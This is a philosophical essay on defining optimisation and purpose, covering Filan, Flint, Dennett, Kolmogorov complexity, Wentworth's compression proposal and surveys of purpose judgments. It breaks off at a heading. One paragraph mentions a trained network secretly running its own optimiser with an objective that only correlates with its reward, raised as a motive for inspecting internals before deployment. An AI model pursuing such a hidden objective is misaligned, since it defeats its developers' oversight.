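In 2018 Daniel Filan, who works on AI alignment, argued against a family of definitions that he thought included Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, as restated in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (Filan, 2024), a system optimises an objective if the objective is met better than it would be if we removed the system or randomly scrambled it.

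One of his counterexamples, which he credits to Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. The cap is a rigid object that does no optimising, but it seems to optimise the amount of water in the bottle because the water would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. Its purpose is derived, like the hammer's, because somebody made it to keep the water in.

Yudkowsky had a condition that excludes the cap. He said we should treat something as an optimiser only if there is no better description that leaves out optimisation. When a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. The cap also has a short mechanical description, as a stiff piece of plastic that closes the neck of the bottle, and this is enough to predict that the water will stay inside.

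Filan's other example is his liver. If it stopped working, he would die and his income would stop, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be without it. Given how the rest of his body works, he finds it hard to imagine anything else his liver could do that would make him richer. This suggests that the liver optimises his bank balance, and we can't rule that out by giving a short mechanical description of the liver, because it carries out too many chemical reactions. The conclusion is still wrong, because what the liver does is break down toxins, make proteins and produce chemicals for digestion.

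Suppose that only one in 1,024 random rearrangements of a liver would keep its owner alive, and that the owner earns the same with any liver that works. The liver then scores 10 bits for its owner's income. It also scores 10 bits for the tidiness of the owner's garden and for anything else that depends in the same way on the owner being alive. Because all these effects get the same score, we can't use the score to identify which of them the liver is for.

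Filan later said that he does consider the liver an optimiser, since it helps to keep conditions in the body steady, but he rejects the claim that it optimises income. Readers suggested two ways to draw this distinction. The first is to look at what the liver senses. It responds to the blood and not to its owner's income, which brings back the idea of feedback. The second is to look at the steps between a cause and its effect. The liver affects income only by keeping its owner healthy, so health seems a better candidate for what it optimises. But the liver affects health only through particular chemical changes, so by the same reasoning those would be even better candidates. The reader who suggested this recognised that something has to stop the regress, or the only thing the liver optimises is its exact physical effect on the world.

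Filan also gives an example of the opposite error. Suppose he is playing the board game Go well, by imagining the results of different moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or drops dead. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is trying to lose. As with the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the effect of removing something depends on what can replace it.

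Filan wants a definition we could check by looking at how a system works inside. He is uneasy about excluding anything with a simpler mechanical description, because he thinks a program can be easy to predict from its code and still be an optimiser, for instance if it falls short of the best result in complicated ways. Yudkowsky himself says the condition concerns an observer's knowledge more than physics, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a collection of moving parts without needing to mention goals. Two observers who know different things could therefore classify the same brain differently, but a physical definition should give everyone the same answer.

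Filan also has a practical reason for wanting a definition based on an algorithm's internals. Suppose engineers train a neural network to earn a high reward. Without their knowledge, training might produce a network that runs its own optimisation process, with an objective that has so far correlated with the reward. The engineers would want to discover this before they used the network, but a definition based on behaviour would require them to run it first. We can sometimes tell from an algorithm's internals that it is optimising. For example, a program that climbs a slope step by step improves its objective a little with each step. Looking back on his 2018 post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a general definition of this kind.

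### A square root that corrects itself

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) considers the whole system instead of looking for a part that does the optimising. The system includes both what changes and what changes it, such as a house, its building materials and its builders. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

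Flint imagines sealing builders in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and reasons to do the work. Left alone, this physical system tends towards states that contain a house like the one in the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A disturbance that kills the builders ends this tendency, so the basin has limits.

His simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It uses the objective (*x*² − 2)², which is smallest when *x* is √2 or −√2. The slope of this function at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and the program repeatedly takes a small step downhill, so that

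*x* becomes *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

At a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. Once the estimate is close to √2, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 5, the next step gives 4.54, and the estimate then falls back towards √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed one of their working variables like this.

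Flint writes that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, but that is not true of this program. We can rewrite the step as

*x* becomes *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²).

The factor in brackets is positive as long as *x*² is less than 252, so an estimate between 0 and about 15.9 stays positive and eventually reaches √2. By symmetry, an estimate between about −15.9 and 0 reaches −√2. When *x*² is greater than 502 (*x* above about 22.4 or below about −22.4), the factor is less than −1, so the estimate changes sign and grows with every step.

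| Starting estimate | After one step | In the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| 15 | 1.62 | √2 |
| 16 | −0.256 | −√2 |
| 23 | −25.5 | Grows without limit |

For starting points between 15.9 and 22.4, the first step overshoots zero. Those up to about 21 lead to −√2. Above that, the starting points form narrower and narrower bands that lead alternately to the two roots.

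The program is therefore an optimising system, but only for starting estimates within a definite range. If someone overwrites an estimate of 1.4 with −3, the program recovers but settles on −√2, so it has returned to its target only if we count both roots as targets. The range also depends on the step size. With steps a tenth as large, every starting estimate between 0 and about 50 leads to √2, even though the objective is unchanged.

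A review below Flint's essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance moves the system to another state, and if that state is inside the basin, the system will reach its target anyway. The review adds that Flint's target set is simply an attractor, as the outside temperature is for an unheated room. The condition is redundant for the square-root program, where the definition of the basin already covers every change to the estimate. The idea of disturbance matters more when we compare systems, because some can recover from kinds of change that would stop others.

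### Applying the definition

Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if we move it to another street, but perhaps not if we alter critical parts of its memory. Duality is how clearly we can divide the system into an optimiser and what it optimises, such as a robot and the vase it carries. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target that it reaches just as well. For example, changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else.

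On this definition a bottle cap is not an optimising system. The capped bottle stays in the set of states where the water is inside, but it doesn't get there from any larger set. If we put one molecule of water outside the bottle, nothing brings it back. A reader objected that this answer depends on Flint's choice of basin, and imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually end up in the bottle. A real cap of this kind would need a power supply, or it would break the second law. If the basin included only states with all the water already inside, even this cap would not count as an optimising system. We can avoid this problem by always taking the basin to be the largest set of states that lead to the target. With an ordinary cap, that set still includes no states in which water has escaped, so the cap is not an optimising system,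 as Flint said.

A growing tree does qualify. It tends towards its full height from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, and if we cut off a branch, it may grow into a different shape but still ends up full-grown. Flint argues that a tree doesn't divide into an optimiser and an object. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it isn't part of the patch of ground where this tree is growing. The tree's DNA can't grow the tree alone, because it needs the machinery of the cells to make proteins and the rest of the tree to gather water and energy.

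Flint says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. Later in the essay he lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths approach. His first answer is right for an ideal satellite, because the orbits near its own are also closed loops. One reader pointed out that the thin upper atmosphere slows real satellites, so many tend to end up as scorched wreckage on the ground, while a satellite with thrusters can return to its orbit after a push.

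A ball in a valley is an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. But the system also becomes fragile in new ways, because flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concludes that there is a continuous scale from the ball to the robot, with no sharp boundary between systems that optimise and systems that don't.

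### What counting the ball costs

The definition passes the test of not applying to everything, since it excludes colliding billiard balls, the bottle cap and the ideal satellite. But it includes the marble in a bowl and the unheated room, which also caused trouble for definitions based on feedback. Another reader gave the example of a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Ramana Kumar suggested adding a large black hole to a galaxy. Much of the galaxy may then fall in, and Flint agreed that this would be an optimising system under his definition, with a bigger black hole as its target.

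The Dovetail group, which does mathematical research on agents, accepts this consequence. Its *Defining optimization* says that attractors do represent optimisers, and that agents are a more interesting class of them. Its *Order-theoretic optimization* says that a ball rolling downhill is optimising, though it feels no satisfaction. This is a reasonable way to use the word "optimise", but it means that optimising something isn't enough to make it a goal, unless we are willing to say that a warm room has the goal of cooling down.

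Retargetability, or how easily a system's target can be changed, separates some of these cases. A room heated through a thin wall by a neighbour's flat can obey exactly the same equation as a room with a thermostat. But turning the thermostat's dial changes its target using almost no energy, while changing the other room's target means heating or cooling the whole flat next door. We can find this physical difference without knowing what the owner wants.

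But retargetability doesn't always go with purpose. Suppose a marble rolls down a track to a gate that sends it into one of two bowls. A tiny push on the gate changes where the marble ends up, but the gate doesn't give the marble a goal. Trees, on the other hand, are hard to retarget. Flint says that to make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, we would have to change the genes in all its cells at once. If retargetability measured purpose, a thermostat would be more purposeful than an oak, even though the thermostat's purpose is derived and the oak is a better candidate for original purpose.

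The review of Flint's essay suggests that the missing condition is learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the ball reaches the bottom only where the ground slopes that way. Without this condition, the review says, runaway global warming would count as optimising for higher temperatures. Considering many possible worlds would also let us assign a goal to the torpedo in an empty bay, though someone would still have to choose the worlds.

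### No function for the liver

Flint says that a person working to make money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimising system. But he thinks it generally makes no sense to ask whether a part such as the liver is doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true engine of locomotion.

Flint is right that there may be no single part that does the optimising. However, his definition identifies targets only for whole systems and doesn't cover what their parts are for. The fuel pump in his comparison is not what moves the car, but it has a function, which is to deliver fuel to the engine.

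We could try to add functions to the definition by damaging each part and measuring how much the basin shrinks. This would be a version of Robert Cummins's account, with reaching the target as the capacity. But without the liver, no state of the person leads to a high bank balance, so the liver would once again have the function of making money. Choosing survival as the target gives a better answer, but the person is an optimising system for both targets, and the definition gives no reason why the liver's function should depend on survival and not on the bank balance. Matthew Tugby may be right that functions depend on goals, but we would still need a rule for deriving a part's function from the whole's goal.

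The definition also has trouble with malfunction. Under it, as under the definitions based on feedback, a thermostat with a faulty sensor counts as a good system with a different target. Flint says that a system "dies" when a disturbance pushes it out of its basin, so that it no longer moves towards its old target. But this applies equally to a stone and to an animal in cardiac arrest, so the definition is no basis for calling the animal's heart a broken pump.

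### Which states, and for how long

Flint insists on describing an optimising system physically, down to the arrangement of its atoms, so that the description includes the part that does the optimising. Classical mechanics makes this difficult. According to Liouville's theorem, a set of possible states of an isolated system can change shape as it moves through state space but always keeps the same volume, so a large basin can never shrink into a small target. One of Flint's readers made the same objection in terms of entropy. When a mushroom grows in a closed box of soil, entropy increases, so there are more ways to arrange the atoms afterwards than before.

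The ball in the valley seems to contradict the theorem because we are tracking only the ball's position. As the ball slows, friction passes its energy to the atoms of the ball and the ground, which can share that energy in vastly more ways than the ball's overall motion could hold it. The set of possible positions shrinks almost to a point, but the set of complete physical states doesn't shrink. To call the ball an optimising system, we have to group together all the states in which it is at the bottom and ignore the differences in heat. Yudkowsky's ranking leaves out the photon of waste heat in the same way.

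How strongly a system optimises can depend on how we group its arrangements. Flint thinks the universe as a whole is at most a very weak optimising system, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum entropy, so its target set is almost as large as its basin. If we instead group arrangements by how they look on a large scale, nearly all of them count as a single state, a uniform gas. The target is then one state among many, and the universe is a powerful optimising system.

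A choice of variables can also make a simple program look powerful. Suppose a program only sets a variable to zero, and we measure its strength by how many times larger its basin is than its target. If the variable has 8 binary digits, the program reduces 256 possible values to one, which is 8 bits of optimisation. With 64 digits it achieves 64 bits, though it is no more sophisticated. The reader who raised this problem thought we might choose the simplest adequate description of the states, but doubted that this would make the measure fully independent of the person choosing.

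We also have to say how long to watch. A tree sealed in a chamber with soil and air may be fully grown after a century, but it will eventually run out of energy and decay, until the chamber contains only a uniform gas. Flint admits that over a long enough time there are no optimising systems. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or counting only what happens up to some time *T*. He doesn't consider this a serious problem, because physicists routinely describe a thermostat as keeping a house within a range of temperatures without adding that the house will one day fall apart.

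That is a fair reply for the thermostat, but in other cases the answer depends on *T*. A satellite in a low orbit has no target over a few hours but may have the ground as its target over several years. *Defining optimization* describes a more general difficulty with time. In an ergodic system, which eventually spreads out over its whole state space, optimisation can only be a temporary feature of its path.

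### Targets without an end point

Some goals have no end point. A person can want more money whatever their bank balance, and someone who wants to travel as fast as possible can always hope to go faster. To cover such cases, several of Flint's readers proposed replacing the target set with an objective that the system tends to increase. Flint replied that for any system, we could then find some ranking of states that it climbs, so everything, or at least everything that changes, would count as an optimising system.

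Another reader pointed out that optimisation needn't take time. A program could find the *x* that minimises (*x*² − 2)² by setting the slope to zero and solving the equation. It would return √2 without making a series of improving guesses, so there would be no estimate to disturb. Yudkowsky's measure gives this program the same score as one that reaches the same answer step by step, but Flint's definition clearly covers only the step-by-step program.

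Later work has mostly returned to rankings. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) builds on Yudkowsky's ranking and gives an example of why outcomes matter. A person repairing a tractor reads a manual and drives to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal, watched by an observer who understands nothing about farming. The observer notices nothing unusual until, much later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. The observer can tell from the corn, but not from any single action, that somebody was steering events. On Flint's approach, the observer would do better to interfere, for example by hiding the piece of metal, and see whether the corn still grows.

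The Dovetail group also uses orderings. *Order-theoretic optimization* says that once we have ordered a system's states, we can easily see whether the system is moving up the ordering. To compare how strongly two systems optimise, we typically also need something like a probability distribution or a utility function, which gives each state a number. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure required similar inputs, and we still need a source for the ordering.

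According to *Defining optimization*, there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and the group calls finding one a core research problem. Its difficult cases include the bottle cap and a problem like that of the jumbled coin flips: whatever a system does, someone can claim that it was optimising for exactly that outcome. The group doesn't think this defeats the whole approach, but it expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with the claim.

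## The jigsaw puzzle and the heron: purpose as the shortest description

Perhaps a thing has a purpose when mentioning the purpose makes its description shorter. Saying that a device keeps the room near 20 degrees, for example, replaces a long list of temperatures. But a goal invented to fit a jumbled sequence of coin flips takes as long to state as the sequence itself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out an early version of this idea. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later called this strategy the intentional stance. To use it, we work out what it would be rational for the system to do, given those beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's summary of his book on the subject, any system we can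 predict in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting a chess computer. From the physical stance, we calculate its next state from the laws of physics. From the design stance, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, we ignore the physical details and assume the machine will do what its designers intended. Most people treat their own computers this way until something goes wrong.

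Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict people by physics alone. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to pick up wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by tracking every particle, and can't understand how the Earthling did it. If a road is closed, the car takes another route and still arrives. *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that human affairs contain patterns that absorb such disturbances, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

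### Dots and bets

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows the same picture six times, with different amounts of random error, to explain when a pattern is real. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, we can describe the stripes and list the nine wrong dots, which takes about 70 extra bits. With 10% wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 420 bits. With 50% wrong, it takes as many bits as the full list, and nothing of the pattern is left. Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it.

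His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its eight neighbours that are on. In principle, somebody could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict what the grid will do perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at each step. An observer who guessed that it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one. The second method takes vastly less work but sometimes fails, since the program might play badly or a stray pattern of cells might drift in and break it.

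Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett describes two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong often, while Brown uses a complicated one and is wrong less often. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. He similarly denies that there is a deep fact about what something is for, even a heart.

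### The shortest program

Dennett's rule relies on a measure that Andrey Kolmogorov, Gregory Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff devised independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of symbols *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare two strings of a million binary digits. A program that prints the results of a million coin flips has to contain practically all of them, but a program for 010101… only has to print "01" half a million times. The paper also uses conditional complexity, *K*(*x*|*y*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* given *y* as input. For example, the program for a recording of speech can be shorter if it has a library of speech statistics as input.

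These lengths depend on the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the program. If *U* and *V* are two general-purpose machines, then for every string *x*

*K*_U(*x*) ≤ *K*_V(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that makes *U* imitate *V*. We simply put this program in front of *V*'s shortest program for *x*. Since *c* is the same for every string, the choice of machine hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones. Someone could even build a machine that prints one particular jumble whenever its program is the single digit 1. Suñé and Martínez accept the standard answer, which is to choose a machine that is itself very small, so that there is little room in it for such tricks.

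No general method finds the shortest program that produces a given file. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) explain why we can never be sure that a file is as small as it can get. We would have to run every shorter program, but some never stop, and we can't reliably tell them from programs that stop after a very long time. Anyone can check a shorter description once we find it, but a claim that no shorter one exists is usually a guess.

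### A program that maximises

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses these ideas with Ramana Kumar and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Wentworth guesses that many kinds of alien mind would look at the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and conclude that they are supposed to fit together. He wants to know what pattern in the pieces would lead such different minds to the same conclusion. His suggestion is that the shortest program for some data has the form

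choose the *x* that maximises this objective, subject to these constraints.

If a program of this form is much shorter than programs of other forms, Wentworth says the data are "well-modeled as having been optimized" for the objective.

We can try this on a square jigsaw of 100 pieces. Suppose that we already know the exact shape of every piece, and that the pieces have no picture on them. To describe the finished puzzle, we have to say which piece goes in each place and which of four ways round it is. A plain list of this information takes

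log₂(100!) + 200 ≈ 525 + 200 = 725 bits.

A maximising program could instead choose the arrangement with the most matching edges. All 180 joins match in the finished puzzle, and we can assume that no other arrangement achieves this, except the whole puzzle rotated. The program's length depends on the programming language, but if it is 300 bits, it saves 425 bits.

A saving this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ programs of 300 bits or less, and each prints at most one arrangement. There are about 2⁷²⁵ arrangements, so at most about one in 2⁴²⁴ has a program that short.

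Now suppose that somebody takes *k* pieces out of the finished puzzle and puts them back into the gaps at random. We can still use the maximising program if we add a list of exceptions, which takes log₂(100!/(100 − *k*)!) + 2*k* bits. (This ignores the few bits needed to state *k*.)

| Pieces moved | Program plus exceptions | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 bits | 425 bits |
| 10 | 386 bits | 339 bits |
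| 25 | 511 bits | 213 bits |
| 50 | 711 bits | 14 bits |
| 52 | 726 bits | None |

The saving disappears once about half the pieces are out of place, even though the other half still fit together. On a reference machine where the program took only 200 bits, more pieces could be out of place before the saving disappeared, so the point at which the arrangement stops looking purposeful depends on the choice of machine.

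The same calculation connects this proposal to Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation. If all arrangements are equally likely, the number of bits the maximising description saves equals the arrangement's optimisation power minus the length of the program that states the objective. For the jigsaw, the saving is 725 − 300 = 425 bits. The proposal counts the bits needed to specify how outcomes are ranked, whereas Yudkowsky's formula takes the ranking as given.

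### Driftwood and a Go player

Petersen suspected that we see the jigsaw as purposeful only because we know that somebody made it. Suppose Petersen had spent decades collecting driftwood from around the world that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He asked Wentworth whether those pieces were supposed to fit together. Wentworth answered that the pile is supposed to fit together, though the individual pieces were not while they lay scattered among all the other driftwood. He gave the same answer for a pile that the sea happened to wash up in one place. If the pile gradually spreads out, the advantage of describing it as optimised shrinks until the pieces look like any other driftwood.

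The best description of the lucky pile is wrong about the pile's history, since nobody collected the wood. This makes the proposal a rival to selected-effect accounts. The proposal would give the swamp heart the function of pumping, as Kumar wanted, because the swamp heart and an ordinary one have the same shortest description.

Wentworth's other example is a neural network trained to play Go. Instead of listing all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, we could send the number and size of its layers and the objective it was trained on. He concedes that the weights would still look quite random to someone who had this message, because training starts from random numbers. The saving depends on how many bits it takes to record those starting numbers. If a generator produced them from a short seed, the training program and the seed could reproduce every weight, and the saving would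 be enormous. If they were truly random, recording them might take about as much space as recording the finished weights, so the message might not save anything.

Training also doesn't find the best possible network. Wentworth suggests perhaps replacing strict maximising with quantilising, which means choosing at random from the best few per cent of options. That would cover things that are good at what they do without being perfect.

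### Rocks, assembly rules and light

Petersen objected that we can compress the description of a rock too. If we know the laws of physics and the conditions in which the rock formed, we can describe it in far fewer bits than a list of its atoms would take. The shortest description of everything may even be the laws of nature plus the initial state of the universe. So a short description isn't enough to give a thing a purpose, and the maximising step has to distinguish things with a purpose from things like rocks.

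But it is hard to say when a program needs that step. A program could also finish the jigsaw by putting a corner piece in the top left, then filling the rows in order, each time adding a piece that matches its neighbours. If the pieces are distinctive enough, this rule gives the same result as maximising the matching edges, without referring to the best arrangement, and it may take no more bits to write. A room at a steady 20 degrees raises the same problem, since "print 20 every day" is shorter than "print the temperature closest to 20 every day".

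The difficulty is general, because we can turn any program into a maximising one by adding a few instructions that choose the *x* scoring 1 if it equals the program's output and 0 otherwise. We can also replace any maximising step over a finite set of options with a loop that tries each one and remembers the best so far. Each change adds only a fixed number of bits, so if the proposal is about how a program is written, maximising programs can never be much shorter than the others. The proposal would have to specify which calculations count as maximising, regardless of how they are written, and exclude objectives that merely contain the answer.

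Light shows that even a natural maximising description needn't indicate a purpose. Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above a pool, and a coin lies 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to one side. Light travels about 4/3 times as fast in air as in water. If it enters the water *x* metres to the side of the lamp, its travel time is proportional to

√(1 + *x*²) + (4/3)√(1 + (1 − *x*)²).

This is smallest when *x* is about 0.59, and that is where the light enters, although a straight line would cross the surface at 0.5. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat stated the principle in the seventeenth century: light takes the path of least time. (Strictly, the time only has to be stationary, so that tiny changes in the path hardly affect it. Light that bounces off the inside of a round mirror can take a path that is longer than its neighbours.)

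"Choose the path that minimises the time" has the form Wentworth describes, but nobody thinks light is trying to reach the coin quickly. Light leaves the lamp in every direction, and each ray bends at the surface according to a local law. The sine of its angle in air is 4/3 times the sine of its angle in water, both measured from the vertical. The law doesn't depend on where the coin is. The ray that happens to hit the coin is the one that satisfies Fermat's principle.

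### What the observer already knows

Wentworth replies that we should measure the saving relative to what an observer already knows. He points out that we can write physics itself in a maximising form, using the principle of least action, a more general relative of Fermat's principle. An observer who knows physics has already made that saving, so we should count only the extra bits that a further maximising step saves. For the path of light, it saves none. For a heron's beak, it may save many, because the objective of catching fish helps a biologist predict its shape, while the laws of physics alone don't.

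This also answers the objection about the rock, provided the observer has limited knowledge or computing power. Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, someone who knew the exact early state of the universe and could calculate without limit might derive the heron from physics without referring to its purposes. Petersen accepts that a maximising description may have an advantage only for observers who lack that knowledge or computing power.

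A drawback of relying on background knowledge, though, is that what counts as purposeful can change as a person learns more. Someone who had noticed that light takes the quickest path but didn't know the local laws could reasonably call it purposeful, but would have to withdraw this after learning some optics. Kumar regards the dependence on background as an advantage. He wants an objective measure of which patterns are real, given an arbitrary starting point such as a mind, a culture or an evolutionary history. Petersen adds that, given a starting point and a choice of reference machine, a thing is compressible in a certain way whether or not anyone describes it that way. Two people who disagree could therefore both be right relative to what each knows, but neither could make something purposeful just by thinking of it as purposeful.

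The calculation allows for some ambiguity about purpose, although Kumar had worried that the proposal would rule out real ambiguity in cases such as a hammer used as a doorstop. "Drives nails when a person swings it" predicts the hard flat face, the heavy head and the length of the handle, while "holds a door open" predicts little except the weight. The first objective should save more bits, so a hammer is mainly for driving nails even if nobody uses it for that. If two objectives saved about the same number of bits, the proposal wouldn't determine which one was the purpose. Kumar and Petersen both expected such ties, and Petersen thought Dennett would take them as a reason to deny that there is one deep fact about a thing's purpose.

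### Exceptions and failures

If two pieces of the finished jigsaw are in the wrong places, the shortest description is probably still the maximising program, with about 17 bits of exceptions. Suñé and Martínez describe a general technique for separating a pattern from its exceptions, called a two-part code. The first part specifies a set *S* of which the data are a typical member, and the second says which member they are. The total length is

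*K*(*S*) + log₂|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of members. Applied to a noisy picture of a cross, the first part captures the cross and the second captures the noise.

A heart with a hole between its chambers could be described similarly, by specifying a pump and then the hole. A swamp heart that forms in cardiac arrest and never beats would also be a broken pump if the shortest account of its valves and chambers is that they are good for moving blood in one direction. A stone has no such description, so it isn't a broken version of anything. The description also excludes noise from the heart's functions, because an object that maximised thumping wouldn't need valves that open only one way.

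However, an exception isn't necessarily a failure. A white dot in one of Dennett's black stripes breaks the pattern, but there is nothing wrong with the dot. The maximising program also ranks the alternatives, and every departure from the maximum scores lower, so we can say that the hole makes the heart worse at pumping. But the ranking doesn't settle whether pumping badly is worse for the heart or only lower on a scale that we found useful for describing it.

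Near the end of the dialogue, Petersen himself said that a heart may be well modelled as the product of optimisation for pumping, but that this might be different from saying it is supposed to pump. Kumar replied that if something works for a thing we care about, it is supposed to keep working, which makes the standard depend on what somebody cares about. Wentworth warned against treating the question as moral. The spike protein of the COVID-19 virus presumably has the function of getting into cells, and we can say so without wanting it to succeed. They didn't settle the matter. The proposal offers a way to recognise a malfunction, but it doesn't yet explain why a departure from the shortest description would be a failure.

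### From ascription to theorem

Wentworth has also set out a general method for turning concepts such as purpose into mathematics. It starts from how people ascribe purposes and has three steps, which he calls cognition, convergence and corroboration.

He first asks what it means for him to think of a heart as being for pumping. He answers that he models the heart as something that has been optimised to pump. At this stage he is making a claim only about his own thinking, not about hearts, and he admits that introspection often misleads.

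The second step is to ask why different people agree about purpose. Long before Darwin, people could see that something had shaped the heron for a purpose, though they were wrong about what, and they agreed to some extent about what its parts were for. They couldn't see the heron's ancestors, so they must have been responding to some pattern in the heron, or perhaps in its immediate surroundings. Wentworth wants to find that pattern and prove that many different minds would recognise it.

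His proposed answer is that the heron has many parts in improbable states, all "in a consistent direction". Its legs, neck and beak are all unusual arrangements of matter, and all unusual in ways that help it survive. If we rearranged them at random, they would almost certainly no longer do so.

The last step, corroboration, is to prove that the pattern behaves as purpose should. Ideally, a theorem would establish that the pattern occurs approximately if and only if something has optimised the system. If this claim turned out to be false, the counterexamples would show that either the definition or the original intuition needed to change.

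None of this is proved. Wentworth calls his candidate underspecified and isn't very confident in it. "Improbable" needs a baseline, as Yudkowsky's measure does, though Wentworth suggests that compressibility on a simple machine might provide one. "Consistent direction" is harder to define. The direction must at least have a short description, or we could invent a direction to fit any arrangement.

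Even a short description may not be enough to show that something was optimised. After a storm, all the wheat in a field may lie flat and point east. Each stalk is in an unusual state, and one short description covers them all, but nothing has optimised the field. We can exclude this case by saying that flat wheat isn't improbable once we know about the wind. But then we have to specify in the theorem what the observer knows, and an observer who knew enough about evolution might not find a heron improbable either.

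### What people go by

Psychologists can test the claim that people converge. *From Artifacts to Human Lives* (Prinzing, Rose and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies with 3,430 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories about artefacts, institutions, human lives, sacred objects, animals or body parts. After each story, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement such as "The purpose of the Jolly Candy company is to sell rocket pops".

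The first study, with 1,170 participants, varied whether a thing was created for a certain use and whether people now used it that way. Both facts mattered for every kind of thing, but to different degrees. The table gives the estimated effects in points.

| Kind of thing | Created for the use | Now used that way |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Institutions | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Human lives | 1.9 | 2.4 |
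| Sacred objects | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Animals | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Body parts | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Participants often disagreed when people used an object differently from how its creator intended. For sacred objects used in unintended ways, the average answer was in the middle of the scale, but most individual answers were near one end or the other. Participants didn't divide into one group that always went by design and another that always went by use. Prinzing and colleagues suggest that each person may have two concepts of purpose and apply one or the other in a given case.

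In the second study, with 1,136 participants, each story described something with a present use that its creators hadn't intended. The stories varied how well the thing did the job and whether the job was morally good. Effectiveness raised agreement that the present use was the thing's purpose by about one point on average, while morality made almost no difference. People were nearly as willing to say the company's purpose was to sell rocket pops when the sweets contained an addictive drug as when they contained something like vitamin C.

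The third study, with 1,124 participants, swapped the creators and the users, so in some stories humans made a sacred object and a god later used it. Much of the difference between institutions and sacred objects depended on whose intentions were involved. For an institution, the owner's intention counted for 3.2 points and another party's for 1.5. For a sacred object, a god's intention counted for 2.7 and a human's for 0.6. Prinzing and colleagues think people may treat certain beings as having authority over a thing's purpose, although they found no such pattern for artefacts or human lives.

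These results partly support the first step of Wentworth's method. If ascribing a purpose means modelling a thing as optimised for something, then what its creators intended should matter, and it did. It is less clear why present use should matter so much, since a family that hangs up drinking straws as wind chimes hasn't reshaped them. The results also suggest that many judgments depend on facts outside the object, because the same straws could have either history and either use. Effectiveness, which comes closest to a present physical property, affected judgments less than design or use did.

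But the studies don't test whether people can recognise purpose by looking. The stories stated what things were made for, so participants, unlike someone watching a heron, didn't have to work it out from the parts. A direct test would show people unfamiliar organisms and mechanisms with no explanation, and measure whether their guesses agreed with each other and with what the parts do.

A small pilot study in *Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2020) comes a little closer. In it, 40 people were asked to name the "true purpose" of six things in their own words. For clocks, 90% said telling the time, and for vultures, 78% said eating dead animals. But 73% also said that the purpose of coal is to produce energy, and 65% that the purpose of magnetite, a magnetic mineral, is to attract objects. Nothing optimised coal or magnetite for these effects, so people can agree on a purpose without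 detecting optimisation. They may have named the best-known use or effect of each thing. The question also presupposed that each thing had a purpose, so it is hard to know how many people would have said so unprompted.

### Are trees for birds?

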